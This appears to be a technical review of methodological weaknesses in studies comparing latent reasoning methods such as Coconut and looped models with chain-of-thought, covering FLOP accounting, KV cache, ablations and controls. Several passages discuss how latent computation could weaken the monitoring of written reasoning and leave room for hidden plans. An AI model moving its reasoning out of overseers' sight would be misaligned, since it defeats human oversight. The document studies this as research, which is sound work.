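# Methodological weaknesses in comparisons of latent reasoning with chain-of-thought

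## Written and latent reasoning, and how their computation is counted

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries in its internal vectors instead of writing out as text. The established alternative is chain-of-thought (CoT), in which the model writes its working as text before answering. Many papers since 2024 report that latent reasoning matches or beats written reasoning, usually in far fewer steps. Much of that evidence comes from small models, synthetic puzzles and comparisons with weak text baselines, and the two methods often use different amounts of computation. Judging whether latent methods could compete with the text reasoning of frontier models therefore requires checking what each comparison held equal.

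Latent reasoning matters for safety as well as compute. People can read and check a written chain of thought, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call such monitoring an important mitigation for AI safety. People could do much less of this monitoring if a model did its long computations in vectors.

### Tokens, layers and forward passes

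A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. The vector that comes out of a layer is called a hidden state. One pass through the whole stack is called a forward pass. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

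Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for an earlier token, but layer 1 cannot use anything from layer 30. A 30-layer model therefore has only 30 layers' worth of sequential steps per pass, however many the problem needs. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model feeds each chosen token back into the first layer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state.

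According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰ without CoT. These are roughly the problems that a large circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds. With T written steps, the transformer can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* found that a chain whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds much more on sequential problems.

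Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest run of elementary operations that a model can perform without passing through something a person could interpret, such as a written token. Their upper bound is 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so 27 times the parameters raises the bound only 2.6 times. If the model instead feeds its hidden states back to itself, the bound grows with the number of layers multiplied by the number of latent steps, so a hundred steps raise it about a hundredfold. This added depth makes latent reasoning attractive, but it also worries people who rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

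### Three families of latent method

Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), takes the most direct approach. It skips generating a word and uses the final hidden state at one position as the input at the next, in place of a word embedding. This vector is called a continuous thought, or latent step. In the notation of *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026), ordinary generation turns the hidden state *h* into probabilities, samples a token *x* and feeds back its embedding *E(x)*, while latent reasoning feeds back *h* or a projection of it. After a set number of latent steps, the model returns to text and answers. A pretrained model has not been trained on such inputs, so it needs further training. Hao and colleagues use a training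 curriculum that replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts stage by stage.

One variant of latent reasoning, *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), stays closer to words. Instead of picking one next token, it feeds back the average of the token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If the model puts 0.6 on "add" and 0.4 on "subtract", the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "subtract". The method needs no training. Zhang and colleagues chose mixtures over hidden states because models above about 7 billion parameters typically use separate weights for reading tokens and predicting them, which leaves hidden states in a different space from inputs. They report that the resulting chains stay readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless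 classes token mixtures with hidden-state feedback, because the model never saw a sum of several embeddings in pretraining.

Looped models, also known as models with recurrent depth, still generate text one token at a time and can write a chain of thought, but they run some of their layers several times before producing each token. Huginn, for instance, has a few layers that run once at the start, a block that repeats, and a few layers that run once at the end. Unique parameters are the weights a model stores, counted once however often it reuses them. Effective depth is the number of layer applications each token passes through, including repeats. In an ordinary transformer the two are tied because each layer runs once per token, whereas looping increases effective depth without adding unique parameters.

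*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can reproduce any deterministic computation that CoT performs, using the same number of iterations. The proof shows only that some setting of the weights could do this, and training may never find that setting. It also counts iterations, which can differ in the amount of computation they require. A loop over a whole problem reprocesses every token in it, whereas a written step adds one token.

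### The price of a token

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rules of thumb that researchers still use. For a model with N parameters, excluding embeddings, processing one token takes about 2N FLOPs, and training on one token takes about 6N. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a code-generation model, explains both figures. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as many FLOPs, because it needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs.

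For a looped model, N must count the parameters applied to a token, not those stored. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of how to train such models, does this by multiplying layers by loops and adding the output head, which turns hidden states into token probabilities.

A model with 20 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers has about 1 billion parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, N ≈ 12 × layers × width². At 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, writing 100 tokens takes 2 × 10⁹ × 100, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. If the model instead loops its whole stack four times per token, each token takes 8 × 10⁹ FLOPs, so writing only 25 tokens still takes 2 × 10¹¹. With hidden-state feedback, each continuous thought takes one ordinary pass, so using fewer steps does reduce computation.

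| The same 1-billion-parameter model | Steps | Trips through the 20 layers | FLOPs | Memory for keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 100 tokens | 100 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 16 MB |
| Looped four times | 25 tokens | 100 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 16 MB |
| Continuous thoughts | 25 latent steps | 25 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 4 MB |

The table slightly favors the looped model because it leaves out the computation used to read the question. For a 100-token question, the ordinary model uses another 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs and the looped model another 8 × 10¹¹. The looped model's total is then two and a half times the ordinary model's, though it produces a quarter of the output.

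The 2N rule also leaves out attention over earlier tokens, which takes more compute as the text grows. For the model above, attention adds less than half a per cent at 100 tokens of context, which is negligible. But current reasoning models write much longer chains. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B used about 12,000 tokens per correct solution on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. At that context length, attention would increase the small model's compute per token by about half. The 2N rule therefore underestimates the compute that long written chains use, and so also underestimates the saving from any latent method that actually shortens them.

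### The KV cache, latency and cost in bulk

The last column of the table refers to the KV cache, which stores the key and value vectors that attention needs from every earlier token at every layer. Storing them avoids recomputing them, but the cache grows with each token. The looped row assumes that every loop keeps its own keys and values. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that the cache for LLaMA 2-13B, an open model from Meta, takes 6.7 GB for a single text of 8,192 tokens, compared with 26 GB for all the weights. The caches for four such texts therefore take more memory than the model. For a model with over 500 billion parameters, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) puts the cache at 3 TB for 512 requests of 2,048 tokens each, which is three times the size of the model.

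Memory is also why the time a user waits and the price of serving many users can point in different directions. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest case, a short text on one chip. Let *p* be the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the chip's FLOPs per second and *b* the number of requests it handles together. Then

time per token = max( *p*N / *B* , 2N*b* / *C* ).

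The left-hand term is the time to read the weights from memory, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. With one request, reading takes most of the time and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Until the two terms are equal, adding requests takes almost no extra time, so each one reduces the chip time per token. The terms are equal at *b* = *pC*/2*B*, which is 240 requests on the Google chip in the textbook's example.

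Batching helps less with long texts, because requests share the weights but each needs its own cache of keys and values. With 8,192-token texts on eight of those chips, the textbook's ideal throughput for LLaMA 2-13B is 201 tokens per second for one request and 964 for 240 requests together, less than a fivefold gain. The 240 requests would also need 1,634 GiB of memory, but the chips have only 128 GiB. If the cache were a fifth of the size, the ideal throughput at 240 requests would rise to 4,529 tokens per second.

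So timing one request at a time mostly measures how many sequential passes a method makes. It is a poor guide to what the method would cost a company with thousands of users, where FLOPs and cache size matter more. Looped models, for example, need little storage but are not fast. *Closing the Loop* finds that an ordinary model generates text about three times faster than a looped model with the same number of parameters, in line with the ordinary model's lower compute per token.

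*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), which predates Coconut, Soft Thinking and Huginn, concludes that no single measure of efficiency is enough to compare models. In its plots, the Universal Transformer, an early looped design, compares well with ordinary transformers on quality per parameter but poorly on quality per FLOP. The paper also concludes that matching two models on parameter count does not make a comparison fair when one of them reuses its parameters.

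### nostalgebraist's two questions

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked two questions about this literature that are still the right ones to ask. They appeared in a comment on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), a review on the forum LessWrong.

A compute-matched comparison tests a latent method against an ordinary transformer that uses the same number of FLOPs, in training or at inference, and examines how the result changes as compute grows. Recurrence has benefits, but transformers owe much of their success to avoiding it, which lets them train on all positions of a text in parallel. The extra compute that latent steps require could also be used in other ways: "you could just make a bigger transformer instead". Showing that latent steps beat no steps does not answer this objection. On a quick reading, nostalgebraist found no result in the papers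 under review that answered it.

Latent reasoning could be a substitute for written reasoning or a complement to it. A substitute would reduce the amount of text a model needs, but if latent steps instead make each written token more useful, the best model may write as much as before. Comparisons between a purely latent model and a purely written one assume that the two kinds of reasoning are substitutes. nostalgebraist doubted this assumption, by analogy with scale. GPT-4 could presumably do some things in one pass that GPT-3.5 needed a chain of thought to do, and people responded by giving GPT-4 harder problems rather than asking it to write less.

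Written reasoning may remain in use for a technical reason, though nostalgebraist called the argument hand-wavy. A recurrent hidden state has a fixed size however large the problem is, whereas a written chain stores keys and values for every token, so a model can record a thousand intermediate results and look one up later. Arike accepted the framing but argued that, among models of roughly equal ability, the one that can do least in a single pass is still preferable for safety because it has less room to form hidden plans.

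### What a comparison can leave unequal

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) is sympathetic to latent explanations but concedes that latent methods often change a model's internal dynamics and its compute budget at the same time. A better score then has at least two possible causes.

The first things to match in a comparison are the training data and the backbone, which is the pretrained model on which researchers build a method. Two methods built on different backbones also differ in what those backbones learned. Huginn has no backbone in this sense, because its developers trained it from scratch on a highly curated mixture with only as much general web text as it needed for basic language ability. As Arike notes, its training data therefore confounds its scores on reasoning benchmarks. Using the same backbone for both methods removes most of the problem. It also allows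 a useful control, the no-CoT baseline, in which researchers train that backbone to answer directly, with no intermediate steps. A latent method that barely beats this baseline may be using a shortcut that reaches the right answer without the steps the task was meant to require.

Models that match exactly in inference compute can still differ in training compute, which is easy to overlook. In *Closing the Loop*, a looped model at three loops and an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters both apply 72 layers to each token at inference. But the looped model trains with four loops, or 96 layer applications per token, and runs its output head after every loop. Its training takes 1.4 times as much compute per token, while the ordinary model stores 2.7 times as many parameters. Coconut mainly adds training time, because an example with *n* continuous thoughts needs *n* + 1 forward passes that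 cannot run in parallel. Caching only avoids repeated arithmetic.

The gaps in compute can be large at inference. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compares Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs its layers four times, with two ordinary Qwen3 models. Ouro uses 6.75 times as many FLOPs per token as the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.63 times as many as the 4-billion-parameter one. The paper reports these figures and correctly describes the result as a trade-off between compute and accuracy. Latent steps can be checked easily with a pause-token control, which gives the model the same number of extra positions but fills them with a fixed learned symbol that carries no information forward. If the control does as well as the latent method, the gain comes from the extra computation rather than the content of the latent steps. The control matches FLOPs but not sequential depth,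 since the model can process all the pauses at once.

Tuning effort is the hardest factor to detect from a paper. Researchers adjust learning rates, schedules and step counts until their own method works, but may run the text baseline with inherited settings. Dehghani and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where a later team retuned a published baseline called Rainbow and found that it improved with much longer training. For the same reason, they reject claims that a new method nearly matches an old one with far less training computation if nobody has tried to reduce the old method's computation. Similarly, a model trained to write a terse chain of thought might close much of the length gap claimed for latent methods.

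## Coconut: GPT-2 on arithmetic and logic puzzles

Research on continuous thoughts largely goes back to December 2024, when Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut. They worked mainly with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and compared Coconut with written CoT on arithmetic problems and two kinds of logic puzzle. Coconut scored lower than CoT on arithmetic (34.1% vs. 42.9%) but higher on ProsQA, the harder puzzle (97.0% vs. 77.5%). The ProsQA result is the paper's main evidence that latent reasoning can beat written reasoning. But in the paper's control runs, almost all of the improvement on ProsQA comes from the training curriculum, which the CoT model did not get.

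### Removing the written steps stage by stage

A marker after the question switches the model from generating text to feeding its hidden state back as input, and a second marker switches it back to text for the answer. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of latent steps worked about as well, so they used that. Two-step and eight-step problems therefore get the same number of latent steps.

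The curriculum starts with ordinary written solutions. At stage *k*, *k* × *c* continuous thoughts replace the first *k* written steps, where *c* is the number of thoughts per removed step. In one GSM8K problem, a man cuts his grass back to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. The grass grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the task is to find what he pays in a year. Four short equations solve it. Coconut uses two thoughts per step on GSM8K, so training on this problem goes as follows.

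| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Text the model still learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 3 × 100 = 300; answer 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 3 × 100 = 300; answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 3 × 100 = 300; answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 × 100 = 300; answer 300 |
| Final | 6 | answer 300 |

The training loss covers only the remaining text. It sets no target for a continuous thought, so training shapes the thought only through its effect on later text. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model may find a better representation of a step than language offers. It also means a thought can contribute nothing to the answer if the model finds another way to reach it.

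On GSM8K, the curriculum starts from a trained CoT model. According to the instructions in Meta's *Coconut* code release, users first train with written CoT, then continue from a checkpoint with about 40% validation accuracy. The Coconut model thus gets the CoT model's training plus its own, but is still less accurate than written CoT.

### Three datasets

In the GSM8K runs, GPT-2 is trained on the 385,620 training problems of GSM8K-Aug and tested on 1,319 problems. Written solutions average only 25 tokens because their steps are bare equations.

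ProntoQA is an older set of puzzles built from statements about invented categories, such as "Each yumpus is a lorpus". The model must classify a statement about a named individual as true or false. Each puzzle in these runs takes five links to solve. Hao and colleagues trained on 9,000 puzzles and tested on 800. They consider ProntoQA fairly easy for step-by-step prediction because its chains have few branches.

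ProsQA's puzzles are designed to require more planning. Each asks which of two invented categories a named individual belongs to, so guessing scores 50%. A program grows a graph with two families of concepts, one descending from that individual and the other from a second starting point. Each new concept gets a random number of parents, about 1.5 on average. The program rules out parents from the first family for 35% of new concepts, rules out parents from the second for another 35%, and allows any parent for the rest. It is also more likely to pick parents deep in the graph, which makes the chains longer. The right answer comes from the individual's own family, and the wrong one comes only from the other. On average, a graph has 23 nodes and 36 links, and the shortest solution is 3.8 links long. The training set has 17,886 puzzles and the test set has 500.

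Here is one ProsQA puzzle from the paper, where "terpus → brimpus" means "every terpus is a brimpus". The model receives the same 23 facts as sentences in scrambled order.

- **Tom's side:** Tom → terpus, dumpus; terpus → fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus; gerpus → brimpus, lorpus; brimpus → lempus; fompus → yerpus.
- **The other side:** Alex → rempus; Davis → shumpus, fompus; shumpus → rempus, yimpus, timpus, boompus, rorpus; rempus → rorpus; rorpus → scrompus, yimpus; yimpus → boompus; boompus → timpus.
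- **Question:** is Tom a lempus or a scrompus?

The shortest solution is Tom → terpus → brimpus → lempus. A model that writes this out from the start can go wrong early, because dumpus, fompus and lorpus all lead nowhere useful. Working backwards is much easier, since only brimpus leads to lempus. A weakness of the puzzle is that a model could answer correctly without finding the path. The facts form two clusters, connected only by the fact that Davis is a fompus, so the model could just notice which of the two categories is in the same cluster as Tom.

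### The scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. iCoT (implicit chain-of-thought) is an earlier method by Yuntian Deng and colleagues that deletes the written steps token by token without replacing them. Coconut's curriculum adapts this method.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
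| No-CoT baseline | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| iCoT | 30.0 (2.2) | 99.8 (3.0) | 98.2 (8.2) |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 16.4 (2.2) | 77.7 (3.0) | 75.9 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut, no curriculum | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |
| Curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Curriculum, pause tokens | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |

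The token counts for Coconut include its six continuous thoughts, but the counts for the pause-token runs exclude the pause tokens, which the model also has to process.

Other groups have reproduced the main scores, so the dispute is about what causes them. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reran the GPT-2 experiments with the original settings. Their Coconut model scored 34.2% on GSM8K against 42.0% for their CoT model, 99.9% against 100.0% on ProntoQA, and 96.3% against 77.7% on ProsQA.

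ProntoQA provides little evidence for comparing these methods. Direct answering already scores 93.8%, and Coconut's one-point lead over written CoT is a difference of eight puzzles out of 800. Two of the controls score slightly higher than Coconut.

### On ProsQA, the curriculum does the work

Coconut differs from the no-CoT baseline by having continuous thoughts and training with the curriculum. The controls test these differences separately. On ProsQA, a model with neither scores 76.7%. Adding only the thoughts doesn't improve the score (76.1%), while adding only the curriculum raises it to 95.5% and adding both raises it to 97.0%.

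Coconut beats written CoT by 19.5 points, and the curriculum without any thoughts accounts for 18 of them, or 92%. Replacing the thoughts with pause tokens raises the share to 98%. The remaining 0.4-point difference between Coconut and the pause-token control equals two of the 500 test puzzles and is smaller than the 0.8-point run-to-run spread that Hao and colleagues report for the control. iCoT, which has neither thoughts nor pauses, scores higher than Coconut.

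Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the pause-token control on GPT-2 in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. On ProsQA, written CoT scored 79.0%, the pause-token control 95.4% and Coconut 98.0%. The continuous thoughts could therefore account for 2.6 points, slightly more than in the original experiment, though the 95% confidence intervals for Coconut and the control overlap. The control still achieves 86% of Coconut's gain over written CoT.

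Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA win differently. They argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search the graph breadth-first and drop bad paths as it goes, while a model that writes text must commit to one step at a time. In one case, their CoT model failed as this account predicts, reaching a dead end and then making up a link that was not in the puzzle. But the control with no thoughts has no way to carry such a search from step to step, and it scores nearly as well. Whatever the continuous thoughts encode, the model does not need them to reach about 95%. Hao and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they remark that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two puzzle sets, but in their abstract they present the ProsQA result as an advantage of latent reasoning.

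One of the paper's own experiments suggests why removing written steps helps the model so much. Hao and colleagues trained a variant that also saw examples from other stages of the curriculum, with a probability of 0.3, so that they could vary the number of latent thoughts from zero to six and have the model write out the rest of the chain. With zero thoughts, the model wrote a complete chain of thought, as the CoT baseline does, but got more answers right. Their explanation is that ordinary CoT training rewards the model only for getting the next step right, whereas hiding the early steps forces it to look further ahead.

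If that is correct, at least part of the text baseline's deficit comes from how it was trained, not from its use of text. A fair comparison on ProsQA would test Coconut against a model that writes out its reasoning and was also trained with a curriculum of this kind. In the headline comparison, only the latent model had the curriculum.

The deficit also depends on model size. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) used both methods to train GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a newer family of small open models.

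| Backbone | Written CoT on ProsQA | Coconut on ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the gap is 1.7 points, or five of the 300 validation puzzles. These are single training runs, and the GPT-2 scores come from the best checkpoint on those same puzzles, which probably inflates them for both methods. Even so, the trend is clear. Very small models have trouble writing out a path through a small graph, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model hardly does. The ProsQA result therefore gives little reason to expect latent reasoning to beat chain-of-thought on larger models.

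### On arithmetic, the thoughts help but text is still ahead

The results are different on GSM8K. The no-CoT baseline scores 16.5%. The curriculum alone raises this to 21.6%, adding pause tokens raises it to 24.1%, and replacing them with continuous thoughts raises it to 34.1%. So of Coconut's 17.6-point gain over direct answering, 5.1 points come from the curriculum, 2.5 from the extra positions, and 10 from the continuous thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found nearly the same difference between the pause-token control (26.4%) and Coconut (35.7%), and here the confidence intervals are far apart.

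The arithmetic result is the paper's best evidence for continuous thoughts. Unlike ProsQA, the arithmetic problems seem to require something that the curriculum alone cannot supply. The pause-token control does not match Coconut's sequential depth, so the 10-point difference could come from the extra depth, from the information that the thoughts carry forward, or from both. Cui and colleagues, among others, have separately studied whether the trained model's latent vectors produce its answers by removing the vectors or replacing them with noise.

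Coconut also depends on its training curriculum. Without it, Coconut scores 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the no-CoT baseline. The model does not learn useful latent steps from questions and answers alone, so Coconut in this form still requires training on a large set of the written solutions it is meant to replace.

Written CoT still scores 8.8 points higher than Coconut. Hao and colleagues do not dispute this, but argue that Coconut offers a better trade-off between accuracy and length. To test this, they trained text models to skip the first one, two or three written steps, or all of them, and found that accuracy fell quickly as more steps were removed. Accuracy fell much less when two continuous thoughts replaced each missing step. This comparison is useful because the text models generate about as many tokens as Coconut. It does not include a text model tuned to write shorter reasoning,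 but the written steps are already bare equations, so there may not be much left to cut.

### Short chains, and one request at a time

These short chains of thought limit how much compute Coconut can save. On GSM8K, the Coconut model generates 8.2 tokens and the CoT model 25, but both also have to process the question. The question about the grass is 42 words long. Counting one token per word, which is an underestimate, the CoT model processes at least 67 tokens for a question of that length and the Coconut model at least 50. By the 2N rule, Coconut therefore needs about three quarters of the FLOPs. The saving could be much larger for a model that writes thousands of tokens per problem, but only if a handful of latent steps could replace them, which these experiments don't test.

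Hao and colleagues also measured time per problem on an Nvidia A100 chip.

| Seconds per problem | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT baseline | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Written CoT | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Coconut | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Coconut is about three times as fast as written CoT on GSM8K and ProsQA, and nearly eight times as fast on ProntoQA, where the written chains are longest. These timings come from running one problem at a time, and the paper reports that time is roughly proportional to the number of new tokens. The timings are therefore a fair guide to how long a single user would wait, but not to the cost of serving many users, where the smaller difference in FLOPs would matter more.

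Coconut is slower to train than written CoT because the gradients have to travel back through the whole sequence of latent steps. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) timed this kind of training on inputs of 128 tokens and found that the time grew linearly with the number of latent steps, to roughly ten times as long at ten steps.

Coconut does not always take longer to train than written CoT. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on other question sets, Coconut with five latent tokens took about an hour per model, while written CoT took about four. They used GPT-4o to write the solutions in prose, so the solutions were probably much longer than GSM8K's equations. Which method trains faster depends on how much text the latent steps replace.

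### More latent steps do not raise accuracy

Latent reasoning can compete with long written reasoning only if extra latent steps improve accuracy. The original paper has some evidence that they do on GSM8K. Accuracy rose steadily as Hao and colleagues increased the number of latent thoughts per written step from zero to two, and they took this as a sign that latent thoughts can build on each other as written steps do. But with three thoughts per step, accuracy fell slightly and varied more between runs.

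Amos and colleagues used Coconut to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model about twelve times the size of GPT-2. They used the same kind of arithmetic data and increased the number of thoughts at each of the curriculum's three latent stages.

| Latent steps | Accuracy (%) | Speed relative to written CoT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.65 | 3.14× |
| 9 | 33.48 | 2.53× |
| 12 | 31.29 | 2.08× |
| 15 | 32.35 | 1.77× |
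| 21 | 32.65 | 1.38× |

Accuracy was identical at six and 21 steps, but most of the speed advantage was gone by 21. The scores in between differ by about as much as chance would produce on a test set the size of GSM8K's. Amos and colleagues describe the effect as a modest improvement, but their figures show no improvement.

On the same backbone, written CoT scored 60.5%, direct answering 34.1% and Coconut 32.65%, so Coconut did no better than a model that does not reason at all. The results were similar on questions that require combining two facts. When the fine-tuning data contained those facts, written CoT scored 54.8%, Coconut 33.7% and direct answering 33.5%.

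There is reason for caution because Amos and colleagues were presenting a rival method, Thinking States, and ran Coconut from the official code, mostly with its default settings. Those settings were chosen for GPT-2, and a team that wanted Coconut to work on Qwen might have found better ones. But if Coconut had only been short of computation, we would expect more steps to help, and they did not.

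### The Llama results

Hao and colleagues report results for larger models in an appendix. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 26.0% with direct answering and 31.7% with Coconut, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 42.2% and 43.6%. The table omits written CoT, the most important comparison, so the results can show only whether Coconut beats direct answering.

In the runs by Amos and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.5% with written CoT, about 17 points more than Coconut on a Llama model five times as large. This is only a rough substitute for the missing comparison on Llama. Because the backbones and training runs differ, it provides little evidence about the exact size of the gap there, but it makes a gap in favor of written CoT likely.

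Even the gain over direct answering is uncertain at 8 billion parameters. The difference is 1.4 points, or about 18 of the 1,319 test problems. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *n* is the number of problems, the standard error of the difference, treating the two scores as independent, is

√( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* ) = √( [0.436 × 0.564 + 0.422 × 0.578] / 1,319 ) ≈ 0.019,

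or 1.9 points. The observed difference is therefore only about 0.7 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to +5.2 points. Coconut could be slightly harmful at this size, or it could help by several points.

This calculation is somewhat conservative, because it ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems. A paired test would use only the problems that one model got right and the other got wrong, and it could detect a smaller difference. But a net gain of 18 problems would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two models differed on fewer than about 90 problems, or 7% of the test. That would be surprisingly few for two separately trained models that both get more than half the problems wrong. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, which would widen the interval further.

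The evidence is firmer for the 3-billion-parameter model, where the 5.7-point difference is more than three standard errors, so Coconut probably did help. Model size made a larger difference: without any reasoning, the 8-billion model scored 16.2 points higher than the 3-billion model. This is relevant to nostalgebraist's objection, raised under Arike's review, that the compute for latent steps could go into a bigger model instead. It doesn't settle the objection, because the appendix matches neither training compute nor inference compute. The larger model uses more than twice as many FLOPs on every token, while Coconut adds only a few positions at inference and uses most of its extra compute in training.

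Hao and colleagues acknowledge that Coconut's gains are smaller on Llama than on GPT-2, and suggest that extensive pretraining on text makes it harder for larger models to switch to latent reasoning. This is plausible, but none of their experiments tests it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, written CoT added 26 points to direct answering and Coconut added none, so lack of room for improvement is a poor alternative explanation, at least for that model.

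They also reply to the broader criticism that Coconut does not beat written reasoning in general. They write that the paper was meant to show the promise of latent reasoning and open up a new direction, and that surpassing written CoT in general will probably require substantial work on latent pretraining. That is a reasonable defense of a first paper on a new method, and it implies that fine-tuning a text model with Coconut's curriculum is unlikely to be enough. They cite Huginn and other models that learn latent representations during pretraining as encouraging progress, but add that nobody has yet explicitly optimized those latent spaces for reasoning.

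## Tests of whether the latent steps produce the answer

When a latent model and a text model both score 80% on a benchmark, the result is evidence for latent reasoning only if the latent model would do worse without its latent steps. If it would still score 80%, the comparison is between written reasoning and direct answering. Coconut's ablations raise this possibility for ProsQA, where a model trained with the same curriculum but no latent steps does nearly as well.

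Researchers have used three tests of whether latent steps produce the answer. They remove the steps from a trained model, or corrupt them with random noise or vectors from another problem, and see whether its answers change. They also retrain the model with a control that breaks the recurrence, such as pause tokens. Removal and corruption measure how much a trained model depends on its latent steps. Retraining measures how much the model gained from having them, and the two amounts can be very different.

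### Removing the steps

Cui and colleagues tested four latent methods on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, using GSM8K-Aug and ProsQA. Coconut and CODI supervise the latent vectors only loosely. CODI mainly trains the model to reach the same internal state before its answer as it does after written reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must recover each written step from its latent vector, and CoLaR trains each vector to match an average over several words of the written solution.

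Cui and colleagues removed latent steps by inserting the end-of-latent-reasoning marker early. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT scored about the same on ProsQA with zero steps as with their usual number, while CoLaR fell to roughly the 50% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with the number of steps. With zero steps, CODI on Llama still solved about 30% of the problems, while CoLaR solved almost none.

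In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained a no-CoT baseline on the same backbone and dataset as CODI, and it scored 30.1%. CODI scores about the same, 30%, without its latent steps, and the steps add about 25 points. Cui and colleagues treat that 30% as a sign of shortcuts, but it is more simply explained as what the model can achieve by answering directly. CoLaR's accuracy collapses without its latent steps, as it should if the model really reasons in them. But even with the steps intact it scores only 25.2%, below the no-CoT baseline, so a model can depend entirely on its latent steps and still do worse than one that has none.

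Aswal and colleagues ran the removal test on GPT-2 models, including the pause-token control and a Coconut model with an altered curriculum. That curriculum mixed in examples from other stages, as did the one for a variant that Hao and colleagues trained. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
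| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-token control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Two groups have found that latent models need few or none of their latent steps to answer ProsQA questions. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed Coconut's thoughts, accuracy fell by at most one point on backbones of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how much of its reasoning a model needs before its answer stops changing. In their GPT-2 runs on ProsQA, the chain-of-thought model needed 98% of its written steps, while the latent models needed at most 4% of theirs. On GSM8K, the chain-of-thought model needed 99%, Coconut 69% and CODI 54%.

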